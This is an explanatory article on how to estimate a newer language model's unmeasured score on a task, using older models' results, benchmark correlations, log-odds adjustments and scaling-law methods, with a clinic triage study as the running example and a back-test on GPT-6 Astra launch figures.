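# Estimating what a newer AI model can do on a task it has not been tested on

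## When does anyone need to estimate a score that was never measured?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new ones every few weeks or months. Researchers measure how well a model does a job with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks of professional work are slow to run, particularly those that need patients, clients or expert graders, and new models come out faster than anyone can test them. People who must decide about a new model therefore often estimate its score from an older model's score on the same task, the new model's scores on similar tasks, or both.

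In a typical case, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+ on ten medical scenarios. For each scenario, the model chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed beforehand on the right one. Over 60 attempts per scenario, GPT-4o chose correctly 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

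Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, pointed out that the study covered only those three models, according to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*. When the study came out in February 2026, ChatGPT was already running GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May.

Suppose the manager of a clinic wants to know how often GPT-5.5 Instant would choose the right course of action in those ten scenarios. Bean and colleagues could not have tested it. She has a distant predecessor's score, 64.7%, and OpenAI's claim in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that the new model improves substantially on GPT-5.3 Instant across a group of health evaluations. There is some reason to expect a higher score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that, on OpenAI's own health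 benchmark, doctors could still improve the answers of September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newer GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' responses. The manager still has to estimate how far above 64.7% the new model would score and decide how wide a margin to allow.

### The parts of an estimate

The *target task* is the task on which she wants to know the newer model's performance but has no result for that model. Here it is choosing a course of action when given the whole scenario. The definition has to be that narrow because an estimate for the model alone would be a poor guide to how patients fare with it. Bean and colleagues also tested 1,298 people in the UK, and those who worked through the scenarios with a model's help chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Many of those using a model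 left out symptoms that it needed.

The estimate starts from GPT-4o's 64.7%, the *anchor result*, which is an older or different model's measured result on the target task. To adjust it, she needs a *related benchmark*, a test on which both the newer model and the anchor model have scores. OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades replies to realistic health conversations against physician-written criteria, is an obvious candidate if both models have scores on the same version. A HealthBench score for one model can't be compared with a HealthBench Professional score for the other. A medical subject also doesn't guarantee a useful comparison. Bean and colleagues picked 236 licensing-exam questions on matching conditions from MedQA and found that the models' accuracy on them was largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the same models.

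GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Instant belong to the same *model family*, a group of models from one developer that share a line of development. A family can include successive versions, or large and small models released together. The *family gap* is the difference between the scores of two models in a family on a related benchmark. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) cites a gap of 11.0 points that OpenAI reported between GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6, on HealthBench Professional.

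A score also depends on *elicitation*, which is everything a tester does to draw performance out of a model: the prompts, the tools, the time allowed for reasoning, and the surrounding software, or harness. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how much this could matter, using a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in a strong configuration. It estimates that nine successive downgrades would lower the score to 9.9%. This is only a rough illustration, because six of the nine steps are interpolated from other published comparisons and the three measured steps also change the model. Still, it shows why an anchor result from a bare prompt is not directly comparable to a newer score from a well-equipped harness.

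Percentages make poor material for adding and subtracting. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's published scores were 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, a gap of 41.7 points. Add that to 64.7% and the result is 106.4%, which is impossible, quite apart from whether coding has any bearing on medicine. Statisticians usually avoid the problem by working in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate:

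log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A model that succeeds 80% of the time has four successes for every failure, so its odds are 4 to 1 and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Log-odds are zero at a 50% success rate and negative below it. They have no floor or ceiling, and any value x converts back to a success rate between 0 and 100% through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The log-odds scale also stretches the ends of the percentage scale. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, while going from 80% to 90%, which halves the failures, is a step of 0.81. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, which can be a problem with short tests.

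### Which models already have a score

The manager's options depend on which other models have been tested on the target task. She has a score of 64.7% for an older model in the same family, so she can start there and adjust it by the difference between the two models' scores on a related benchmark. Her estimate will carry over any peculiarities of the original test, including its prompts and its choice of ten scenarios.

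Estimating a missing score may be easier on a popular public benchmark, where dozens of models from many developers may have scores and only the newest model's is missing. An analyst can put these scores in a *score matrix*, a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns (most of whose cells are usually empty), and check how models with similar scores on other benchmarks did on the target task. None of these models has to be closely related to the new one. The medical study had three models, which are too few to establish with any confidence how scores on other benchmarks relate to scores on the target task.

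A hospital that writes new triage cases from its own records is in the hardest position, because no model has ever attempted them and there are no earlier scores to learn from. The hospital has only a description of the task and the models' results on other tests, so any estimate depends on a judgement about how hard the new task is.

### How often readers face the problem

Gringras and Salahshoor made the largest attempt to count. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, to screen 112,303 titles and abstracts. This left 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on applied work in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. For each paper, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model tested with the best one publicly available at the time of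 the test. The index gives each model a single number, which the research group Epoch AI fits to scores on many benchmarks.

The median paper was 10.45 index points behind. That is roughly ten months of progress, since the best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

That figure depends heavily on when the tests took place, which most papers do not state. The two researchers could compute a gap for 12,668 papers. Where they had no test date, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median would have been 14.84 points if they had assumed no delay, and 3.83 if they had assumed 365 days. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable index score, the median was 3.52, or between three and four months of progress. These papers are better evidence about timing,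 but they are not a typical sample, since 28% of the medical papers with readable full text gave a test date, compared with 5% of the coding papers. Most papers do seem to test models behind the best available at the time, but it is much less clear whether the usual gap is three months or ten.

Sometimes the model tested in a paper is a weaker member of its family rather than an old version. In 4,014 papers, a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one tested, was already available, and the median difference between the two was 12.63 points. This median is fragile too, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 account for 2,588 of the pairs and their release dates in the index data are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day to match OpenAI's announcement lowers the median to 8.54.

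About half of the abstracts (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%) add to the reader's difficulty by stating their conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. This estimate comes from a language model's labels, which Gringras and Salahshoor corrected against 231 papers that two people had coded by hand. Even the full text often leaves out details needed for an estimate. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was on.

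When a paper named only "ChatGPT", the audit treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably overstates some gaps. A rule that accounts for the paper's date lowers the overall median to 9.01. The keyword search caught an estimated 60% of relevant papers in the two subject areas the researchers checked. They found no clear sign that unfavourable papers tested especially old models.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measures how long medical studies lag behind model releases. The researchers collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. They used text patterns to detect model names in titles and abstracts, then counted the quarters between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication, which was possible for 5,775 records. The mean lag rose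 from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike the gap in index points, this lag includes the time spent on writing and peer review.

Some of the rise is automatic, because a discontinued model gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models. Moving to newer systems offset about 56% of that increase.

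The lag is most worrying in randomised trials, because clinics would most like to rely on them. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Slow trial procedures may not be the main reason. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that had received no release since the start of 2024, and among studies of families still in development, the trials were no further behind than other designs. But only 22 trials tested families still in development, so this comparison could have missed a moderate delay. Across all studies, the method misses any model named only in the body of a paper. It also counts a study that mentions "GPT-4" as testing the latest GPT-4 release then available, which tends to make the lag look shorter than it was.

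For his audit, Iacono chose 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (range 11 to 939). The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 for the 14 preprints. Thirty-five of the 40 studies included a model whose family already had a public successor, but only three clearly reran any of their evaluation on one, so readers of most of these papers would have had to guess the successor's result. All 40 studies tested an OpenAI model. Iacono picked them for variety, coded them alone and used GPT-5.6 to help find and check them, so the counts don't represent the field as a whole.

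### What happens when researchers do retest

None of these three studies reran the experiments it counted, so none shows that a newer model would have changed a result. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". An old finding may hold for every later model, particularly if it concerns the system's users more than the system itself.

In other retests, newer models have sometimes done better than older ones and sometimes worse, so an estimate for a successor has to allow for a fall as well as a rise. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), researchers who had used language models to score transcripts of company calls repeated part of the work with newer models. The older models' counts of transcript length had ranged from a tenth of the true figure to three times it, while the newer models' counts ranged from about half the true figure to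 the full figure. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how well models judge a document's relevance to a search query. With one set of instructions, Google's Gemini Flash matched the reference labels in 42.70% of cases at version 2.5 and 48.28% at version 3.6, then got worse in 3.7 and 3.8. With another set, agreement rose from 44.81% to about 52% and stayed there across the later versions.

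Changing the grader can also change a score. *CARE-MH* (2026), a framework for testing mental-health chatbots, reports that when newer language models replaced the original graders on one benchmark, scores for the same answers shifted substantially on nearly all measures. If the old and new results come from different graders, part of the apparent gap between two models may be due to the change in graders.

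Running everything again would settle many of these questions, but it is often too expensive. The company-call researchers considered it impractical to rescore their whole collection after each release, so they retested on a random sample of 250 calls. Sometimes the older model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study were unavailable when its researchers tried to reach them on 17 August 2026. A tester could not run those ten under the same conditions as the newest model and would have to rely on their published scores.

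## Why should a score on one benchmark say anything about another?

The clinic manager hopes to use HealthBench to estimate how often a new model would choose the right course of action. That makes sense only if models that do better on one test also tend to do better on the other. Across published benchmarks, they usually do. Epoch AI compared benchmarks from its public collection two at a time and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 when models rank in the same order on both tests, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when they are reversed. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough.

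When nearly all tests correlate positively, a few underlying factors can explain most of the differences between models. Every method of estimating a missing score relies on this pattern. Researchers disagree about what causes the pattern, and it is weaker among similar models than the headline correlations suggest.

### Principal components in plain words

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for the underlying factors. On a chart with maths scores on one axis and coding scores on the other, each model is a point. If the two scores rise together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction along the cloud's length, and a model's position in that direction is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component runs at right angles to the first, across the cloud's width.

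A chart of twelve benchmarks would need twelve axes and can't be drawn, but the calculation is the same. The first component is the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining differences as possible without overlapping with the earlier ones.

Researchers measure a component's importance by the share of the total variance (how spread out the scores are) that it accounts for. For two benchmarks on a common scale with a correlation of r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance, which is 87% when r is 0.73 and 50% when the scores are uncorrelated. A large first component therefore just means that the scores correlate, and doesn't explain why they do.

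Factor analysis is a close relative that psychologists developed for human tests. It treats each score as the sum of a shared part and a part peculiar to that test:

score = loading × factor + error

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and there can be several factors. The error term accounts for problems such as confusing instructions or wrongly marked answers. Principal component analysis has no error term, so the quirks of individual tests can affect its components.

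### How many factors are there?

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The correlation between tasks averaged 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). With so few models, the three-factor description fitted the data poorly by conventional standards, but a second method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way.

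Burnell and colleagues also found that scores on the factors don't always rise together. Developers often give a model instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions and answering questions. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50). A newer version of a model could therefore improve on one group of tests and get worse on another.

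*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Scores on their twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73, and one general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four separate abilities like those psychologists describe in people. Fitting four abilities to the scores gave no usable solution, and they settled on the general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

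Their 0.73 is probably somewhat high. Nine of the twelve tests came from a single collection of exam questions, MMLU, and three of those nine correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, which makes them almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the similarity of their tests may have inflated the general factor. Random error in a short test also weakens its correlation with other tests. Among their six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The ten medical scenarios are an even shorter test, so the manager should expect a weaker correlation.

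The two studies found different numbers of factors, but they also used different tests and models, and the result of any factor analysis depends on both.

### Predicting agent performance from simpler tests

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, usually the amount of computation. Researchers normally obtain one by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this cost in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by using existing models.

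One study collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, maths and programming. The first principal component, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second emphasised maths and programming, and the third mainly programming. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, but families differed in how much capability they gained from the same amount.

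To estimate a result on a target task, Ruan and colleagues used a model's scores on the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃. In its basic form, their formula is

log-odds of success on the target task = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

An analyst estimates α and the three β values from models that already have a result on the task. For a model that has not been tested on it, the analyst calculates the right-hand side from that model's component scores and converts the answer back to a percentage.

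The researchers tried this on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two benchmarks that require a model to complete tasks by taking a series of actions. They used data on 27 instruction-tuned models, though not every model had a score on both benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set aside the top 10% of models, fitted the formula to the rest and used it to predict the scores of the models they had set aside. The predictions were close for GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard, even though the models used for fitting were much weaker. Programming scores had a large weight in both formulas, which suggests that a coding test is a good related benchmark for an agent task. However, the researchers set aside so few models that the close predictions may be partly due to luck.

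Their tests on models without instruction tuning offer firmer evidence. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where earlier researchers had seen performance jump suddenly as models grew. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, then used it to predict the results of 30 models trained with more. The component scores gave much better predictions than training computation did. The researchers also published their formulas in advance, in May 2024, and by September had checked them against 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions held up.

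These targets were short tasks with clear answers, so the result is weaker evidence about professional work. The formula also doesn't correct for contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. Contamination can raise a model's benchmark scores, and therefore the estimate based on them, without making the model better at the target task.

### A second factor that separates developers

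In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeated the analysis with newer models, up to GPT-5, and benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance. It gave positive weights of similar size to benchmarks as different as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, the coding test.

The second component was much smaller. Epoch AI compared it with the components of random data of the same shape and judged it borderline significant. Its largest positive weights were on tests of agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It had negative weights on VideoMME, a test of video understanding (−0.35), and on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from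 OpenAI. A typical Claude model in this data was better at agent tasks, and worse at advanced maths, than you would expect from its general level. An estimate of a Claude model's performance based on an OpenAI model's result could easily miss this difference.

The evidence for the second component is fairly weak. Many models had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which could have strengthened existing patterns. Still, the component fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

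Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the general component. One is that a single underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. The other is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because their customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but only the first explanation implies that a new model should improve on a task developers have neglected. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second.

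### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models do better on almost every test, so a general factor might measure little more than size. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on history trivia. If all the scores correlate equally, they provide no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

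In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, with the highest between two tasks that both involve recalling details from structured lists. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and models with more parameters (adjustable numbers) tended to score higher on it. Kearns concludes that this factor is a proxy for model size.

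Kearns's own figures only partly support that conclusion. Kearns fitted a curve that predicts each subtask's score from the number of parameters, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. If size explained the whole pattern, these differences would have been unrelated, but their average correlation was still 0.48. A better measure of scale that included the amount of training data might have lowered it further.

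Kearns then built a new model that accounts for size and converts scores to a scale similar to log-odds. Two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, replaced the dominant one. Converting the scores without accounting for size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor seems to have broken up mainly because of the change of scale.

Kearns's prediction test is more useful for anyone estimating a missing score. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of scores on it and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using parameter count alone, 1.47 using principal components and 1.16 using the new model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and a single subtask accounts for about 70% of it. Both had far lower error than parameter count alone, so scores on other tests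 contain information that parameter count lacks.

The format of the tests is harder to rule out as a cause. All 19 subtasks were multiple-choice, and the software counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its answer. A model that does badly with this format could lose marks on every subtask, whatever the subject, which would look like a difference in general ability. Kearns cautions that the findings may not carry over to open-ended questions. Until someone checks, a multiple-choice score is a safer guide to another multiple-choice score than to performance on written answers or long conversations.

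### Why correlations shrink among close rivals

All these correlations come from groups of models that differ widely. The models on Kearns's leaderboard range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. METR Time Horizons, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and when models are released so close together, two benchmarks may well rank some of them differently.

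A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that, across a wide range of models, scores on a related benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, meaning that about two-thirds of the models lie within 20 points of the average. On average, each extra point goes with one extra point on the target task. Individual models scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 6.57 points. The correlation is then

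20 / √(20² + 6.57²) = 0.95

Now consider only a group of close rivals, whose related scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, a quarter of the original spread. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation falls to

5 / √(5² + 6.57²) = 0.61

In the wide group, guessing the group's average score on the target task for every model would typically be wrong by 21 points. Using the related benchmark cuts this error to 6.6 points. Among the close rivals, it cuts the typical error only from 8.3 points to 6.6. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model with the higher related score also does better on the target task in about 90% of pairs from the wide group, but in only 71% of pairs of close rivals.

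The typical error in points is the same in both groups, which makes it more useful to an analyst than the correlation. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Instant were released two years apart, so the manager can probably learn a good deal about the difference between them from a related benchmark. She would learn much less from it if she were choosing between GPT-5.5 Instant and a competitor released the same month.

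### Skills that a shared factor leaves out

A shared factor describes what tests have in common, so estimates based on it can be badly wrong for a model with unusual training. Meta made CodeLlama 7B by training Llama 2 7B further, mainly on computer code. In Ruan and colleagues' data, this more than doubled the score on the programming test HumanEval, from 12.8% to 33.5%. But the score on MMLU fell from 43.8% to 31.1%, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 77.7% to 60.8%. Anyone estimating CodeLlama's programming ability from those two tests would have wrongly predicted a decline.

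Ruan and colleagues' third component can capture this difference because their data included a programming test and several model families trained on code. No analysis can find a factor for a skill that none of its tests requires. Burnell and colleagues mention writing poetry and novels as abilities that their tasks may have missed. Even with a suitable test, an analysis may barely detect a skill that only one or two developers train, because few models differ on it.

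Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether its scores still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. For the same reason, the manager can't be sure whether triage is unusual. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 Instant heavily on health conversations, its maths and coding scores would probably lead her to underestimate its triage ability, and HealthBench would be the better guide.

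## How is an older result adjusted by the gap between two models of one family?

Suppose GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 Instant both had scores on the same version of HealthBench. The clinic manager could measure how much better the newer model did there and use that gap to raise GPT-4o's 64.7% on the triage scenarios. But there are several ways to calculate the increase, and two that seem sensible can turn the same scores into estimates 17 points apart.

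### Choosing what to compare

The analyst first chooses which older result to adjust, called the anchor. If several older models in the family have been tested on the target task, the most recent model's result is usually the best anchor, because it leaves the least improvement to estimate. With results for two older models, the analyst can also test the method on the target task by estimating the second model's score from the first's and comparing the estimate with the real score.

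The next step is to choose the related benchmarks. Both models must have been tested on them with the same version of the questions, the same grader, the same tools and the same number of attempts. A developer's launch page is a convenient source because one team has usually run both models. Several benchmarks are better than one, especially if their format resembles the target task's. Picking them before looking at the newer model's scores makes it harder to favor whichever benchmark gives the expected answer.

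The analyst then measures the family gap on each benchmark, takes the median if there are several, and applies it to the anchor result.

### Four ways to carry the gap over

In an invented example, an older model scores 40% on the target task and 60% on a related benchmark. Its successor scores 80% on the related benchmark and has never taken the target task. Going from 60% to 80% is a gain of 20 points. It is also a one-third rise in the success rate, and it halves the failure rate from 40% to 20%. In log-odds, the gap is

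ln(0.80 / 0.20) − ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.981

Each description of the gap leads to a different estimate for the target task:

| Rule | Applied to the anchor | Anchor of 40% | Anchor of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the points | + 20 points | 60% | 110% |
| Scale by the ratio | success rate × 80/60 | 53% | 120% |
| Scale the failures | failure rate × 20/40 | 70% | 95% |
| Shift the log-odds | + 0.981 | 64% | 96% |

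The log-odds shift is easier to follow in terms of odds. On the related benchmark, the older model has 1.5 successes for every failure and the newer one has 4, so the odds have risen by a factor of 2.67. On the target task, the older model has 0.67 successes for every failure. Multiplying that by 2.67 gives an estimate for the newer model of 1.78 successes for every failure, which is a success rate of 64%.

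From an anchor of 90%, adding points and scaling by the ratio both give scores above 100%. Scaling the failures gives a possible score here, but it can give an impossible one when the newer model does worse on the related benchmark. If the older model had scored 80% on that benchmark and the newer one 60%, the failure rate would have doubled, and doubling a failure rate of 60% on the target task gives 120%. The log-odds shift gives a score of 20% in that case, and it always gives a score between 0 and 100%.

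Scaling by the ratio and scaling the failures are the same rule, applied to successes in the first case and to failures in the second. They give different estimates, 53% and 70%, and nothing about the task determines whether to count successes or failures. With log-odds the choice makes no difference, because swapping successes and failures only changes the sign.

This doesn't prove that real models improve by equal steps in log-odds. Ruan and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the idea some support, in which the log-odds of success on a target task rise in a straight line with a model's capability scores. But they left the scores on the other benchmarks as percentages, so their results don't directly justify using log-odds on both sides. The 64% is best treated as a reasonable starting figure with a wide range around it.

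Multiple-choice tests need one correction first. A model that guesses among four options scores 25% without knowing anything, so the useful range of the test runs from 25% to 100%. The analyst rescales the score to that range before calculating the log-odds:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

If the target task in the example had four options and the related benchmark had open-ended questions, the older model's 40% would become 20% after correcting for guessing. The same shift would raise that to 40%, which converts back to an uncorrected score of 55%. Without the correction, the estimate would be nine points higher.

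### When the target task responds more or less strongly

A plain log-odds shift assumes that the target task responds exactly as strongly as the related benchmark. An analyst can relax this by multiplying the gap by a slope:

newer log-odds on target = older log-odds on target + slope × family gap in log-odds

A slope of 1 gives the 64% in the example. A slope of 0.5 lowers the estimate to 52%, and a slope of 1.5 raises it to 74%.

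Slopes can differ for ordinary reasons. Suppose a target task consists of five steps that must all go right, while the related benchmark tests the steps one at a time. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task 33% of the time, and a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it 59% of the time. The gap between the two models is 0.81 in log-odds for a single step and 1.08 for the whole task, a slope of about 1.3. A task can also have a slope well below 1. For example, if patients leave out symptoms that the model needs, as many did in Bean and colleagues' study, a better model can improve the results only to a limited extent.

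To estimate the slope, an analyst needs other pairs of models that have taken both tests. Each pair supplies a gap on the related benchmark and a gap on the target task, and the slope is that of the line through zero that fits these points best:

slope = sum of (related gap × target gap) / sum of (related gap)²

Pairs of models with a large gap on the related benchmark get the most weight, as they should, because dividing by a small gap can produce nonsense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, includes scores for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. The score on AutomationBench, which measures whether models can complete business tasks from start to finish, rose from 17.4% to 31.4%, while the score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE fell from 69.9% to 67.4%. This pair implies a slope of −6.7 in log-odds, which would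 mean that every improvement in coding makes a model much worse at business tasks.

There is no firm minimum number of pairs. Ruan and colleagues consider the three to five models in a typical open family too few for reliable predictions from training computation. In one of their analyses, 12 well-chosen models from several families did nearly as well as all 47, and they recommend evaluating 10 to 20. Their formula requires estimating more quantities than a single slope, so a slope may need fewer models, but one or two pairs are clearly not enough. With so few pairs, it is more honest to use a slope of 1 and also report the estimates for slopes of 0.5 and 1.5.

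### A separate efficiency for each family

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, built a fuller statistical version of the same idea. They assume that a model has a level on each of a few hidden skills, and that each benchmark depends on those skills in fixed proportions. For a model with *s* parameters, trained on *t* tokens (words or pieces of words), the level of one skill is

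skill = family efficiency + β₁ log *s* + β₂ log *t* + β₃ (log *s* × log *t*)

All families share the same three β values for a given skill, so an increase in size or training data helps every family equally. Families differ only in the first term, their efficiency at turning resources into skill. It covers everything else that sets a family apart, such as the quality of its data or the training that follows the main run. The researchers borrowed the equation from economics, where it describes how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. A weighted sum of the skills then gives the log-odds of success on each benchmark, with an allowance for guessing. (In a more flexible version, the researchers let the data determine the shape of that last conversion.)

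One model is enough to estimate a new family's efficiency, while giving every family its own slope as well would take at least two models per family. Sharing skills across benchmarks also saves a lot of data. With three skills and twelve benchmarks, each new family adds three quantities to estimate, rather than the twelve it would add if every benchmark had its own efficiency term.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on twelve public benchmarks, using data on 30 open families. For each test family, they included only the smallest model in the data and predicted the scores of the larger ones. Sloth often had smaller errors than the alternatives, including formulas based on training computation alone. In a separate test, the researchers fitted Sloth without the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and predicted those models' scores on the programming test HumanEval with what they call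 "decent accuracy". On AgentBench, they had to drop the family efficiencies to avoid overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable quantities fits chance patterns in the data.

The clinic manager can't apply Sloth directly, because it needs parameter and token counts that developers of leading models seldom publish. Sloth also defines "family" more narrowly, so Llama 2 and Llama 3 are separate families with separate efficiencies, as are the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model. It is therefore built to predict a large model's performance from a smaller one in the same family. To predict a new generation, it usually needs a score from at least one model of that generation.

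The equations help explain the slope in the simpler method. If a single skill determined every score, the ratio between the gains on two benchmarks would be the same for every pair of models, and an analyst could estimate it once and reuse it. With several skills, the ratio depends on which ones improved. Maia Polo and colleagues identified three, which they labelled reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. In the families they compared, instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following, but it raised reasoning in some models and lowered it in others. A slope estimated from small and large models in the same family may therefore be wrong for two models that differ mainly in how their developer trained them after pretraining.

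### A back-test on GPT-6 Astra

A back-test estimates a known score from the other scores and compares the estimate with the actual score. OpenAI's table is suitable because it has scores for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on about thirty benchmarks. OpenAI ran both models itself and reports each one's best score at any effort setting. These are a developer's own figures, but it matters more here that they come from one source.

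Suppose the target task is AutomationBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1% is the anchor result and Astra's score is hidden. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has models carry out tasks through a computer's command line, seems a reasonable related benchmark because both tests require many steps in real software. Sol scored 37.3% on it and Astra scored 57.9%, a gap of 0.84 in log-odds.

Adding points gives an estimate of 38.7%, scaling by the ratio gives 28.1%, scaling the failures gives 45.0%, and shifting the log-odds gives 33.8%. Astra's actual score was 41.4%, so adding points came closest, at 2.7 points too low. The log-odds shift was 7.6 points too low. All four estimates were better than assuming no change, which would have been 23.3 points too low.

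Correcting the log-odds estimate with a slope from Anthropic's models does little more than turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 both have scores on the two benchmarks, and their gaps give a slope of 1.71. A third Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, lies almost exactly on the same line, but using that slope for OpenAI's models raises the estimate to 48.1%, which is 6.7 points too high. A slope of 1.39 would have given the right answer.

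The choice of related benchmark mattered much more than the choice of rule. These are the estimates from a plain log-odds shift, using six of the other benchmarks in the table:

| Related benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Estimate for AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% | 18% |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 91.5% | 20% |
| Internal Data Science Tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 26% |
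| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 34% |
| BenchCAD | 83.3% | 95.9% | 51% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% | 71% |

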